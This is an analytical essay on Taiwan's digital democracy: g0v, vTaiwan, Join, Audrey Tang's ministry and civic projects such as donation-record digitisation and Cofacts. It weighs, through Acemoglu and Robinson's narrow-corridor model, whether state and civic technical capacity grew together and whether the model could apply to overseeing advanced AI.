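# Taiwan's digital democracy: did state and civic technical capacity grow together, and could the model oversee advanced AI?

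## Background: Taiwan's government, its civic hackers and the idea of a balance between state and society

Taiwan's digital democracy is a loose collection of volunteer projects, consultation platforms and government offices that let people use software to follow and influence public policy. It dates from 2012, when a few programmers founded g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a decentralised community of civic hackers, people who build software for public purposes on their own initiative. Officials first quarrelled with these programmers and later asked them for help. In 2016 Audrey Tang, one of g0v's best-known contributors, joined the cabinet. Admirers abroad cite the case because both sides seem to have gained. The government learned to use technology better, and the volunteers kept building tools that the government had not asked for.

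### Government and parties

Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, divides its government among five branches called "yuans". The Executive Yuan is the cabinet, led by a premier, and the Legislative Yuan is the parliament. Voters directly elect the president, who appoints the premier and the ministers. Some of these are ministers without portfolio, who sit in the cabinet but head no ministry. Two of them play a large part in this history.

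Two parties dominate Taiwanese politics. ABC Color's *Líder opositora taiwanesa pide disculpas por derrota electoral bajo presiones para dimitir* (2026) describes the Kuomintang (KMT) as a conservative party that favours close ties with Beijing, and the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) as leaning towards Taiwanese sovereignty. The KMT held the presidency from 2008 to 2016 under Ma Ying-jeou. The DPP has held it since, first under Tsai Ing-wen and from May 2024 under Lai Ching-te. Voters choose the president and the legislature on separate ballots, so a president may face a hostile legislature, as Lai does. After the local elections of November 2026, 世界新聞網's *賴政府布局2028 春節前後「內閣改組」陳其邁閣揆呼聲高* reported that the deadlock between his government and the opposition's larger bloc of legislators continued.

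The KMT imposed martial law in 1949, the year it lost the Chinese civil war and withdrew to the island, and kept it in force until President Chiang Ching-kuo lifted it in 1987. His successor, Lee Teng-hui, introduced direct presidential elections and won the first in 1996. Internet use became widespread in the same years, and *A View from Yushan*, a chapter of Tang and the economist Glen Weyl's book *Plurality*, treats this timing as formative. The chapter is a sympathetic history written in part by a participant.

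### The founding of g0v, 2012

In October 2012 the Ministry of the Interior opened a website that listed the real sale prices of property, to curb speculation. The site could not handle the traffic and worked only on and off for most of the month. Three days after the launch, four Google engineers in Taiwan put the same data on their own map, with search filters. Their version ran smoothly and, according to g0v's own history of its first year, cost them NT$500 (less than US$20).

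Simon Chang, a minister without portfolio who had worked at Google, invited the engineers to a meeting about a week later, and they brought suggestions for working together. Relations worsened after the press compared their tiny budget with the cost of the official site. The ministry blamed the engineers' automated copying for its server problems, and on 14 November it replaced the street addresses on its pages with image files, which made copying much harder. The map closed soon afterwards. The ministry began to offer limited downloads of the data in July 2013 and released it without restrictions in July 2015. The state eventually did what the engineers wanted, but it obstructed them at first and took almost three years.

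The second provocation was a 40-second advertisement in which the government told viewers that its "Economy Power-Up Plan" was too complicated to explain and that they should simply go along with it. A different group of four programmers had entered Yahoo's 24-hour coding contest that week with a project for online window shopping. They dropped it and built Budget Maps, a site that drew each agency's annual spending as a shape of proportional size and let visitors rate how useful each item was. The demonstration won NT$50,000. One of the four, CL Kao, then registered an internet domain that replaced the letter "o" in the government's domain with a zero, so that a citizen who made the same change in an official address could reach the volunteers' version of the page.

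The prize money paid for a hackathon, an event where volunteers meet for a day or two to build software. It took place on 1 December 2012 and filled an 80-seat auditorium at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy. The g0v community still holds large hackathons, now every two months, and says more than 60% of participants have no technical background.

The European Democracy Hub points out in a mid-2022 case study that g0v's Chinese name can mean "provisional government", which hints that the existing one is illegitimate. But g0v's contributors worked in a way that let the government benefit. They "forked" government services, a programmers' term for making an independent, altered copy of a project. They built better versions and published them under an open licence, so that the government could take them over if it wished. g0v (2019), in a manifesto last edited in October of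 that year, declares itself non-partisan and without any single centre or representative. In practice, a minister who wants g0v's help has to go to a hackathon and persuade the people there, because nobody can negotiate on the community's behalf.

### The Sunflower occupation, 2014

On the evening of 18 March 2014, students climbed the fence around the Legislative Yuan and occupied the building. They were protesting against the Cross-Strait Service Trade Agreement, a trade deal with China that Ma's government was hurrying through parliament. They objected as much to the way the government had made the deal as to its contents. Officials had consulted almost none of the people it would affect, and the public heard of it only a few days before the signing. The occupation lasted more than three weeks and became known as the Sunflower Movement.

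Contributors to g0v supplied much of the movement's technical equipment. They connected the people inside the building with supporters outside and online, and built tools for monitoring the police and coordinating donations. Another tool let users type in a company's name to find out whether the agreement would affect it. Tang began helping the night before the break-in, when she provided a mobile data connection for a live video stream of the street protest. In Politics East Asia's interview *Audrey Tang Discusses Taiwan's Digital Politics*, she called herself "just one small petal" of the movement.

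Students led the protest and g0v built its communications, according to the European Democracy Hub and Tang's recollection. Participedia's *vTaiwan*, an entry in an online catalogue of participation methods, goes too far in crediting g0v with organising the movement alongside student activists. The civic hackers contributed a skill that the protesters lacked and that the government turned out to lack too.

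The KMT lost heavily in the local elections at the end of 2014. It is hard to tell how much of the loss was due to the occupation, since Ma was already unpopular after gaffes and corruption scandals in his circle. According to Plurality, the protesters' demands eventually won broad acceptance, and ministers began inviting younger "reverse mentors" to teach them about youth and civil society.

### vTaiwan and Join

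One of those ministers was Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio (not Tsai Ing-wen, the later president). In December 2014, according to Participedia, she came to a g0v hackathon and invited participants to build a platform where anyone in the country could join a reasoned debate about policy. Her practical difficulty was that people who worked largely online had no trade association for a ministry to contact. *From g0v to gov* (Tang, 2015), a set of slides from June 2015, records that officials holding a meeting on telework could not find anyone to represent teleworkers, and that Taiwanese start-ups were registering in the Cayman Islands.

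The volunteers responded with vTaiwan, a consultation process that they run themselves. It combines online opinion gathering with public meetings, mostly on laws about the digital economy. *vTaiwan*, a paper by Hsiao, Lin, Tang and colleagues, dates the launch to 2014. An early discussion, on a new legal form for small companies, opened on 1 February 2015.

In 2015 the government added its own platform, Join, under the National Development Council, the cabinet's planning agency. Anyone may post a proposal on Join, and if it gathers more than 5,000 endorsements, the responsible agencies must reply with a formal explanation. According to Tang's slides, the government ran Join to poll the general public throughout the life of a policy, while volunteers ran vTaiwan to seek rough agreement among people with a stake in an online issue before officials had settled on a solution.

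This collaboration began under the KMT, which lost local elections in 2014 but kept the cabinet until 2016. The European Democracy Hub instead presents it as made possible by the KMT's defeat and an incoming government. Jaclyn Tsai served in the government that the students had occupied parliament to resist. Both platforms therefore started under the KMT and passed to the DPP, which is some evidence that the arrangement does not depend on which party is in power. However, this is only one handover, and the DPP has held the presidency ever since.

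### Tang in the cabinet, and the digital ministry

Tang, born in 1981, left school at about fourteen and was working in software companies by nineteen. The European Democracy Hub calls her a co-founder of g0v, but according to the community's own history, the four contestants at the Yahoo event founded it. Tang seems to have joined shortly afterwards and become known there for a free online version of the education ministry's dictionary. She worked on vTaiwan at Jaclyn Tsai's invitation. When the DPP came to power, it gave her Tsai's role, and she took office as minister without portfolio on 1 October 2016.

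Her task was to persuade government agencies to publish their data and open their decisions to more people. During her term, each ministry had a participation officer, a civil servant who handled public participation, and from 2018 the government held its own annual hackathon, the Presidential Hackathon. The best-known episode came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government rationed scarce masks. Tang got the health ministry to release data on the places that sold them, and g0v programmers used the data to build phone apps that showed where masks were in stock.

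On 27 August 2022 the government opened the Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda), which took over telecommunications, cybersecurity, data and digital industry policy from several older bodies. Tang was its first minister. She left on 20 May 2024, the day Lai became president, and has been an ambassador-at-large since October 2024.

| Who held the digital brief | Post | President's party | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
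| Jaclyn Tsai | Minister without portfolio | KMT | until 2016 |
| Audrey Tang | Minister without portfolio | DPP | October 2016 to August 2022 |
| Audrey Tang | Minister of Digital Affairs | DPP | August 2022 to May 2024 |
| Huang Yen-nun | Minister of Digital Affairs | DPP | May 2024 to September 2025 |
| Lin Yi-jing | Minister of Digital Affairs | DPP | since September 2025 |

Lin's work differs from Tang's, at least in news coverage. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026) reported on his meetings in Washington with officials, think tanks and large technology companies. He may not stay in the post long, as members of the DPP expect that Lai could change the cabinet around the Lunar New Year of 2027. However, Premier Cho Jung-tai said on 1 December 2026 that nobody had yet discussed a reshuffle in any depth, according to 三立新聞網's *九合一選後是否啟動內閣改組？*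 (2026). Tang was the link between the volunteers and the cabinet for nearly eight years, so the period since May 2024 is the first chance to see how the platforms and offices fare without her.

### The narrow corridor

Much of the interest in Taiwan draws on a theory that the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson set out in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They argue that people need a state strong enough to enforce laws, settle disputes and provide public services. Without one, they are at the mercy of whoever is powerful locally, or of rigid custom. But a state with those powers will turn them on its own people unless they can organise, protest and remove their rulers. On this view, liberty survives only where state and society are both strong and roughly in balance. Acemoglu and Robinson call this space a narrow corridor because a country can easily leave it,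 either because the state becomes despotic or because it is too weak to govern. Staying inside takes continual effort, since society has to get better at watching and restraining the state as the state gains new powers.

Taiwan looks like a technical version of this story. In 2012, one of its ministries could not keep a website running. Ten years later, the government had a digital ministry (moda), and the volunteers who had embarrassed the earlier ministry had grown from a few programmers into a large community. Some activists feared that officials would absorb that community and weaken it. In 2022, the European Democracy Hub saw no sign that working with bureaucrats had weakened the volunteers. It cited a g0v project through which citizens report illegal factories on farmland and press the government to act. The example is fair, but it is only one, and the Hub made its judgment before moda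 opened.

This raises two questions. The first is whether the technical abilities of the Taiwanese state and its civic hackers strengthened each other or merely grew at the same time. The second is whether such an arrangement would work for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, which a few companies build and which could cause large-scale harm. In 2012 four engineers could outdo a ministry in three days because everything they needed was on the ministry's public website. The developers of advanced AI publish far less, and nobody can build a rival system in a few days.

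## What it means for state and society to strengthen each other

The claim that Taiwan's government and its civic hackers strengthened each other is causal. Co-evolution here means that each side's gains caused gains on the other side, while neither absorbed the other.

Strengthening here means increasing technical capacity. A state has technical capacity if its own staff, data and equipment let it understand, build, buy, test and regulate technology. Civic technical capacity is the ability of people outside government to build tools, analyse data and check official claims about technology.

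### What people mistake for co-evolution

State and civic technical capacity may both rise because of a shared cause, and Taiwan has several candidates. ASPI's *Digital Democracy in Taiwan*, a page from an Australian think tank, says the internet and democracy "evolved and spread in tandem" there, which describes only their timing. Electronics and communications exports make up roughly 31% of the economy, according to Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, so ministries and volunteer groups can both draw on a large supply of engineers. Pressure from China is another possible cause. The same chapter cites research by the political scientists Fin Bauer and Kimberly Wilson, who found that foreign manipulation tends to unite Taiwanese people against the interference. Such a threat could push officials and volunteers to improve at the same time without either learning from the other.

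Substitution is a different pattern, in which volunteers do a job the state is failing to do and the state never learns to do it. Civic capacity rises, while state capacity stays the same or declines as officials come to rely on outsiders. The 2012 property map would have been an example if the ministry had closed its own site and sent everyone to the engineers' version.

Co-optation is harder to recognise because it looks like success in its early stages. The state adopts an outside group's methods and hires its best people, and the group gradually loses the ability to oppose it. RadicalxChange's *Taiwan Grassroots Digital Democracy That Works*, a favourable account from a non-profit that Glen Weyl founded, reports that tools from outside government have since been "incorporated into Taiwan's governance structure". The Consilience Project writes that the government chose to integrate the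 grassroots movements into its official structure instead of shutting them out. Both descriptions would be equally accurate if the state had absorbed its critics, so to tell co-optation from success, one has to know what the people still outside government can do.

Officials and volunteers may also meet often and get on well without changing how either side works. A minister's visit to a hackathon shows only that the two sides are in contact. If the visits stopped and each side went on as before, the relationship was friendly coexistence rather than mutual strengthening.

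### A model of the contest between state and society

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) uses a mathematical model of a contest between two players to explain why one side's growth could cause the other's. One player is the elite that controls the state, and the other is society, meaning everyone else. The state's capacity is *s* and society's is *x*, each a number between 0 and 1. Both players keep choosing how much to invest in their own capacity, which wears out at a constant rate δ (delta).

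The players compete for the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if *s* ≥ *x* + σ, where σ (sigma) is a random number that stands for luck, so each side's chance of winning depends on the gap between *s* and *x*. The function *h*(*x* − *s*) measures how much a little extra capacity would improve that chance. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that *h* is highest when the two sides are level and falls as the gap widens in either direction, so both sides have less reason to build capacity when one is far ahead.

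They also assume that capacity is more expensive to build from a low base. A government setting up its first tax service, for example, has to train, pay and supervise collectors before much money comes in. In the model, a player whose capacity is below a threshold γ (gamma) pays a surcharge on each unit of investment, equal to the distance below the threshold. Unless its capacity is already at 0 or 1, society invests up to the point where

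*h*(*x* − *s*) = *c*′(*i*) + max(γ − *x*, 0).

The left side is the benefit of a little more capacity. On the right, *c*′(*i*) is the ordinary cost of the last unit of investment *i*, and the final term is the surcharge, which is zero above the threshold. Society's capacity grows when *i* is greater than δ and shrinks when *i* is smaller. The state follows the same rule with *s* and *x* swapped.

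Three long-run outcomes are stable, meaning that the players return to them after a small disturbance:

- an inclusive state, in which both capacities reach 1
- a despotic state, in which society's capacity falls to 0 and the state's settles somewhere between γ and 1
- a weak state, in which the state's capacity falls to 0 and society's settles between γ and 1.

A small difference at the start can decide which of these a country reaches, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose *h* equals 1 minus the gap, the threshold is 0.2 for both state and society, and the marginal cost of replacing worn-out capacity is 0.7. Above the threshold, both grow whenever the gap is below 0.3. If the state starts at 0.60 and society at 0.35, the gap is 0.25 and the benefit of investing is 0.75, which is more than the cost. Both grow until the state reaches its maximum and society catches up.

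If society starts at 0.25 instead, the benefit drops to 0.65 and both sides let their capacity decline. Society falls below the threshold first, the surcharge makes recovery harder, and its capacity goes to zero. The state also shrinks, settling at 0.3, because with no opponent left it has little reason to maintain more. Lowering society's starting strength by 0.10 therefore produces a despotic state with less than a third of the capacity it would have had in a close race.

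The historical evidence for this is suggestive. Acemoglu and Robinson compare Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro, which they argue differed only modestly around 1600. In Brandenburg-Prussia the ruler could override the assemblies that voted on taxes, while in Switzerland the local nobles could not stop the cantons from organising against them. In Montenegro the clans defeated every attempt to build a central government. The theory predicts that the inclusive Swiss state would have ended up with more capacity than the despotic Prussian one, and Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that Switzerland raised about 10% of national income in taxes around 1860, against 5% in Prussia. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because they found no figures for what the Swiss cantons collected at the time and instead scaled up the central government's 1.8%, partly using tax data that begin in 1965.

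The model is more useful on outside threats, which admirers of Taiwan often mention. A threat that strengthens the state can move a country from the weak path to the inclusive one, or from the inclusive path to the despotic one, depending on the earlier balance between state and society. War encouraged the Swiss cantons to unite. It gave Prussia's ruler a reason to raise an army and break the power of his assemblies, and it left Montenegro without a state. So pressure from China alone cannot explain why a state and a society would both become strong.

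Two assumptions limit what we can conclude from the model. First, the three outcomes appear only if the players are fairly impatient. If they care enough about the future, only the inclusive outcome is stable, since even a society with no capacity would accept years of losses to get past the threshold. Second, the income at stake is fixed in the basic version, so the race makes nobody richer. Growth in capacity on both sides could then be wasted effort, as in an arms race, unless the new capacity is also useful outside the contest.

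### The Red Queen race

Acemoglu and Robinson call the race on the inclusive path the "Red Queen effect", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. *Non-Modernization* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) says that the two capacities "coevolve" in this way, but it also includes cooperation, which the contest model leaves out. People who know they can restrain the state are more willing to give it information and let it regulate their lives.

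This half fits much of what happened in Taiwan. According to Plurality, many people adopted phone-based contact tracing during the pandemic largely because health officials worked closely with g0v members who were worried about privacy, and the resulting systems kept the data anonymous and decentralised. If that account is right, the critics' strength made the state more capable. However, one of the book's lead authors is the minister whose office brought the two groups together.

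Elizabethan England is an older case of state and society changing each other. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018), in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, point out that the Poor Laws, a national system of relief, came from local society in Norwich, not the central government. This local practice changed what the state could do. The growing state then drew provincial communities into a more national society, which changed how people organised and led them to make further demands on the state.

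### Separating causes from coincidence

Two imaginary countries each have yearly scores out of 100. In Country A, volunteers improve first. The government learns from them a year later, then releases data that lets the volunteers improve again. In Country B, a foreign threat in years 2 and 5 prompts the government and volunteers to act, but neither pays attention to the other.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
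|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A: state | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Country A: civic | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Country B: state | 20 | 20 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| Country B: civic | 20 | 20 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 50 | 50 |

Every score rises from 20 to 50. Someone who looked only at years 0 and 6 could not tell the countries apart, and comparing Taiwan in 2012 with Taiwan in 2022 has the same problem.

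The order of events helps a little, because the gains alternate in Country A and coincide in Country B. But volunteers usually move faster than ministries. If the threats had come in years 1, 3 and 5, and Country B's volunteers had reacted at once and its government a year later, its scores would have been identical to Country A's.

Better evidence comes from tracing a particular skill between the volunteers and the government. In Country A, investigators should be able to find ministry software that contains the volunteers' code, or officials who learned a method at a hackathon and kept using it. They could also look for a period when the volunteers stopped work. After a year-long break, Country A's government should improve more slowly, while Country B's should not be affected.

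The most practical comparison is between agencies in the same country. They face the same foreign threat and hire from the same labour market, but only some of them work with volunteers. If the agencies without volunteers improved just as much, the volunteers probably did not cause the improvement. Volunteers may prefer agencies whose officials were already keen to change, so a fair comparison would match agencies that were similar before the volunteers arrived.

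### Four tests

By definition, co-evolution requires that the state strengthen society, that society strengthen the state, and that neither absorb the other. The model also requires stability, so an arrangement that falls apart when one minister leaves does not qualify. Taiwan could fail any of these four tests.

| Test | A finding that would fail it |
|---|---|
| 1. Civic work raised state capacity | Similar agencies improved just as much without the volunteers, or officials adopted a tool that they could not run or change themselves |
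| 2. State action raised civic capacity | Volunteers would have built the same things, equally well, without the government's data, money or access |
| 3. Society can still check the state | Groups that used to oppose the government on technology can no longer do so, because they depend on it for money, jobs or data |
| 4. The arrangement outlasts particular people and governments | The platforms, posts or working habits lapse after a minister leaves or another party takes power |

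The second test for co-evolution is whether the state's gains make society more capable. The founding of g0v does not count, because the programmers were responding to the state's failures. The state's release of mask data in 2020 is a better candidate, since g0v programmers could not have mapped mask stocks without it.

A well-designed consultation platform cannot pass the third test by itself either. Acemoglu told MIT News in 2019 that liberty comes from people mobilising and setting limits on their rulers, not from checks and balances or "clever institutional design". A lack of conflict proves little, because silent groups may be content or may have become dependent. The informative cases are those in which the government badly wanted something that civic groups opposed.

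On the fourth test, Plurality concedes that Taiwan's response to COVID-19 was exceptional until about April 2021 but much less impressive afterwards. It suggests that crises may produce a cohesion that Taiwan has yet to make permanent, which would put Taiwan closer to Country B than to Country A.

### Who has presented Taiwan as a case

Plurality makes the fullest case that state and society strengthened each other. It traces a chain of events from the first forked websites to the digital ministry, in which some ministers merged the hackers' designs back into official services and vTaiwan inspired Join. This account describes co-evolution because it identifies what passed from one side to the other.

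However, the chapter does not establish the causes. It says that tracing them precisely is "beyond our scope" and reports national outcomes instead. Taiwan's economy grew by an average of 3% a year over a decade, compared with less than 2% in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Crime is low, and international ratings of its democracy have risen. All this could be true even if civic hackers had no effect on Taiwan's ministries.

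Acemoglu and Robinson have themselves placed Taiwan in the corridor, but their argument concerns democracy and political culture, so they were not endorsing Taiwan's digital programme. A diagram in *Non-Modernization* gives England and Taiwan as examples of the "Shackled Leviathan", their name for a strong state that society keeps under control. Taiwan and China share a Confucian heritage, which over the last 30 years Taiwan has used to support democracy and China's rulers have used to justify rule from above. That change began well before g0v existed. Penguin Random House's page on *The Narrow Corridor* does not include Taiwan in its list of cases, which runs from the American civil rights movement to Lagos.

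One could also object to using Acemoglu and Robinson's theory here at all, because it concerns the whole balance of power between a state and its people, including courts, taxes, elections and protest, while the Taiwanese case concerns technical skill. They acknowledge that they reduce each side's power to a single number to keep the model manageable, and they treat society as one player. In practice, a society can be strong in some ways and weak in others. A country with independent courts and a free press might have nobody outside government who can audit an algorithm, and another might have skilled volunteer programmers whom the police can arrest at will.

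Acemoglu and Robinson measure state capacity by tax revenue, which doesn't show whether Taiwan's ministries can build software. Taiwan's state looks weak on this measure. Plurality puts its tax revenue at 11% of national output, against an OECD average of 34%, though the two figures may not cover the same levies.

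## What the civic hackers can do, and what limits them

g0v's volunteers publish their code, their data and many of their meeting notes. Outsiders can therefore see what they are able to build and what they needed from the government to build it.

### From fork to merge

A project starts when somebody decides that a public service could be better and looks for help, often at a hackathon. Participants told Shareable that the community's motto is "Don't ask why nobody did this, admit you are the nobody first." Once volunteers have a working fork, they put it online under an open licence that lets anyone use, change and republish the code. If officials like the result, they "merge" it back. Among programmers, merging means accepting changes from the copy into the original project. In government, an agency may take over the code, or only the design or the idea.

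The prototype of Budget Maps, the 2012 contest entry, took a day to build, but the idea took about four years to reach the central government, by way of Taipei's city government. Ko Wen-je, an independent, became mayor after the 2014 elections, ending 16 years of KMT control of the capital. He invited g0v participants onto a task force, and the city launched a website that visualised its own budget. The DPP government followed with a site of its own after 2016, according to the European Democracy Hub.

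The licence lets a ministry use whatever the volunteers make, but it gives the volunteers no right to the ministry's data. Much of g0v's early work therefore went into trying to get public records.

Project teams recruit people at the hackathons. Liu and Chiang (2024), in *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy*, write that organisers rarely set goals or restrictions, and that people with opposed political views attend and talk amicably. Teams keep working at smaller meetings between hackathons.

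g0v has no leader and is not a registered legal entity. Liu and Chiang see this as an advantage because the community can survive political threats or the loss of any one member. The drawback is that decisions take a long time and projects have little to do with one another. Ministries also find it hard to contract with such a community or invite it to bid for work, so they have to approach individual projects.

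Civic hackers still need people to organize their events. g0v Jothon, the team that runs the hackathons and raises money, was formally set up in 2014 and has an eight-member steering committee. The Open Culture Foundation, founded the same year, is a registered body that backs such communities, as Lee and Tseng explain in a report on open government that the foundation published.

### Copying political donations by hand

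Taiwan has required candidates to disclose their donors since a reform in 2004. The Control Yuan, the branch of government that audits and investigates officials, made the reports available only on paper and refused to give g0v digital files. Readers had to visit during office hours, and could print pages but not photograph them.

Soon after the Sunflower occupation, volunteers went to the Control Yuan, copied the reports and scanned them. According to g0v's description of the project, they uploaded the scans to shared folders and logged them in a single spreadsheet. A program found where the horizontal and vertical lines on each page crossed and cut the tables into single cells, which the volunteers called "tofu". A website then showed each visitor a cell to transcribe, much like the puzzles websites use to keep out robots. Nobody needed to understand accounts to help, and the public typed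 in 300,000 records.

The work was tedious, and the people doing it knew it should not have been necessary. In a task list from 1 May 2014, one volunteer warned that the cutting program still needed correcting by hand, and suggested that readers could instead put pressure on the Control Yuan so that all this silliness could stop.

The law changed four years later. The table combines dates from the European Democracy Hub, Liu and Chiang, and the Control Yuan's note on the new rules and user manual.

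| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | A reform obliges candidates to disclose their donors, but the reports stay on paper |
| Spring 2014 | g0v volunteers begin copying the reports |
| 2016 | The DPP replaces the KMT in government |
| 2017 | g0v and Mirror Media, a news company, run a second round, and many investigative articles follow |
| November 2017 | The cabinet approves an amendment |
| 29 May 2018 | The legislature passes it, requiring the Control Yuan to publish the reports online |
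| May 2019 | The Control Yuan issues a manual for its new website, where anyone can search and download the reports |

Liu and Chiang write that the digitisation led to the amendment. The digitisation did come first, and it could plausibly have led to the change, because keeping the records on paper achieved very little once volunteers had shown they could put them online. But by the time the cabinet acted, a different party was in power and journalists had taken up the subject. In its note, the Control Yuan justifies the new rules by citing the public's right to know and to oversee public affairs. That reasoning is equally consistent with pressure from volunteers, reporters or legislators.

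The project therefore shows that civic hackers could open a set of records against the wishes of the office that held them, though parliament might have changed the law without them. Drafts or minutes in which officials discussed the project would help settle whether it influenced the change, as would a comparison with other records that the state kept on paper in 2014 and that no volunteers copied.

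The anthropologist Mei-Chun Lee (2020) argues in *Free the Data from the Birdcage* that the project's political significance lay in the shared work of opening the data, not in the facts it revealed. Her argument explains why so many people joined before anyone knew what the records contained. But it understates the importance of the facts, which the reporters used in 2017 to investigate how companies influence policy.

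Under the new law, candidates have three months after an election to file, and the Control Yuan has another six to publish, so voters may still wait nine months for the figures. In *OGP*, Wang (2024), the volunteer who started the project, proposes that donations and spending above about NT$100,000 be reported within 20 days and published within 48 hours of being reported.

### A dictionary and a fact-checking chatbot

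The Ministry of Education's Mandarin dictionary was online, but the ministry reserved all rights in it. In an interview on the Ministry of Digital Affairs website, Audrey Tang recalled that nobody could adapt it for a mobile phone. Dozens of people each downloaded a part, claimed fair use and gave up any rights of their own in the result, which Tang called an act of civil disobedience.

In 2013, g0v recruited more than 500 people online to look for mistakes in the official text, and they found problems in more than 4,000 entries. The campaign grew into MoeDict, a free dictionary named after the ministry's English initials. The ministry later authorised the volunteers to release MoeDict under a Creative Commons licence, a standard set of terms for sharing. The dictionary now includes Taiwanese Hokkien, several dialects of Hakka, and translations into English, German and French.

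Cofacts, which began in 2016, depended much less on the state. A user who receives a doubtful message forwards it to a chatbot, which looks for a match in a public database and returns what volunteers have written about it. Liu and Chiang give these figures for late 2024:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Rumours in the database | more than 45,600, over 98% of them checked |
| Visits to the website | more than 10 million a year |
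| Replies by the chatbot | more than 200,000 a year |
| Messages that volunteers check | more than 15,000 a year |
| Regularly active volunteer editors | about 10 |

If those ten editors do all the checking, each handles about four messages every day of the year. At 15,000 messages a year, the volunteers would have filled the whole database in about three years, but Cofacts was eight years old, so either the pace is recent or they check many messages more than once. The figures don't measure how often the volunteers are right or whether readers believe them.

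A team in Thailand used Cofacts's published code to start its own service in 2019, which has since collected more than 10,000 rumours and fact-checks. In Taiwan, this openness also attracted suspicion. Critics doubted that volunteers with a fully public database could be credible, and in 2021 a rumour claimed that fact-checking accounts existed to monitor people's chats.

### Two studies from close range

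The digital ministry, moda, commissioned Liu and Chiang's study from Wikimedia Taiwan, an association that supports Wikipedia and similar projects, and published it in December 2024. Liu and Chiang reviewed earlier research and interviewed people from nine civic technology communities and projects, four in Taiwan, three in Japan and two in South Korea. In all three countries, work with the government often stopped when the official behind it left office. Many civil servants lacked training in two-way exchange with the public, and rules on procurement and performance targets did not suit groups of volunteers.

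The study cannot show how much the volunteers gained from the state. Liu and Chiang chose prominent projects and did not compare them with projects that had failed or had never dealt with officials. The ministry that commissioned the research is also a partner in the relationship. The researchers had ties to g0v as well. A notice from g0v (2024) lists Wikimedia Taiwan among the co-organisers of that year's g0v summit, and g0v's *Keynote Speech* (2024) contains the notes for a talk Liu gave there. Chiang proposed the next summit in *2026 g0v 零時政府年會啟動提案 / g0v Summit 2026 Kickstart* (2025). These ties make their praise for partnership weak evidence, while their complaints about it deserve more attention.

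The Korean interviews show how a state can weaken its civic hackers. Interviewees said that politicians had falsely accused civic hackers of being foreign agitators and had penalised companies that gave them prize money or computing power. Some project leaders faced legal harassment from new administrations because they had worked with the previous one. One group, NullFull, had difficulty accepting donations because its application for non-profit status was rejected. Civic hackers in Taiwan have quarrelled with ministries, but Liu and Chiang report no comparable treatment there.

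Lee studied a single community, g0v, in more depth. She wrote her doctoral thesis on it in 2020, and her 2025 article on fieldwork methods draws on online and in-person research from 2014 to 2024. Her thesis examines how g0v participants use the word "openness" for open-source code, public data, freedom and democracy. This vagueness let people with different aims work together, but it caused conflict once some of them began working with companies, charities and the government.

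Lee's main example is Tang's appointment in 2016. In *Mei-Chun Lee takes the page 99 test*, Lee (2021) writes that it allowed Tang to promote open data from inside the government, but also "devours g0v's political space". g0v participants responded by staying partly inside the state and partly outside it, a position Lee calls parasitic.

Meichun Lee is an active g0v participant and helped plan the programme of its 2018 summit, according to a biography page (*Meichun Lee 李梅君*). This gave her access an outsider would not have had and makes her criticism harder to dismiss as hostility. But an ethnography of one community cannot show what g0v would have become if Tang had stayed outside the cabinet. Political space also differs from technical capacity, since volunteers may get better at building tools while finding it harder to present themselves as opponents of the government.

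### People, money and recent work

Far more people take part in g0v briefly than stay involved. In March 2016, g0v's *Questions for TechPresident Article* put the number of contributors at more than 1,000, of whom over 300 took part regularly and over 100 were heavily involved. These are rough figures from a shared draft, in which another editor asks whether they came from old slides. About 60% of the 600 or more people at the 2018 summit were attending for the first time.

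Liu and Chiang attribute the turnover to the lack of pay and formal structure, which makes it as easy to leave as to join. Some projects run short of experienced members, and the departure of a prominent contributor affects everyone else. Even a project with thousands of users can depend on a few volunteers working in their spare time.

Observers have also worried that educated young men dominate the community. The organisers have tried to widen it, for example with a workshop on deaf rights at the 2018 summit that used both Taiwanese and Chinese sign language. Groups without programmers can benefit too. When an environmental organisation took its idea for reporting illegal factories to a hackathon in 2020, more than 50 programmers joined. Presenting a project to a room of strangers still takes time and some confidence, and people without a good internet connection are likely to be missing.

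Most of the known money comes from outside government. At the end of 2016, g0v Jothon began giving its own grants to help projects get past the prototype stage. According to g0v, one round offered eight months of development, advisers and an extra NT$100,000 from a partner, and each team could decide how to measure its progress. In its slides for a hackathon in early 2025, g0v thanked the Taiwan AI Academy Foundation and the charitable foundation of MediaTek, a chip company. The German Friedrich Naumann Foundation worked on the second edition of g0v Jothon's *g0v 公民科技專案與社群手冊 v2*, a handbook for starting civic technology projects. With this support, g0v doesn't have to rely on ministries, but it does depend on sponsors.

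The g0v community was still active in 2026. It held its 68th hackathon in July 2025, an average of about one every two months since 2012. Volunteers have organised hackathons on how to cope if Taiwan's internet is cut off, and have tested a mesh network, in which devices pass messages directly to one another when the normal network is down. In 2025, g0v Jothon began helping to run a community space in Taipei for up to 30 people, and in 2026 it started a database of Taiwan's civic technology projects. g0v has also been raising donations for a 2026 summit, whose themes include the relationship between government institutions and the grassroots.

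Its work on AI has focused on language and education. A 2024 project encouraged local teams to build language models and datasets in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. In 2025, g0v Jothon and a Taiwanese foundation ran a study group called "AI for Muggles", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. These activities help people use and adapt AI, which takes different skills from testing the most capable systems for danger.

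### Did the state make the volunteers more capable?

The government helped most with data, most clearly with the mask figures of 2020. The education ministry's permission made MoeDict legally secure, and the disclosure law spared later volunteers from typing in thousands of pages. In the last two cases, however, the state was lifting its own restrictions, and only after volunteers had found a way around them.

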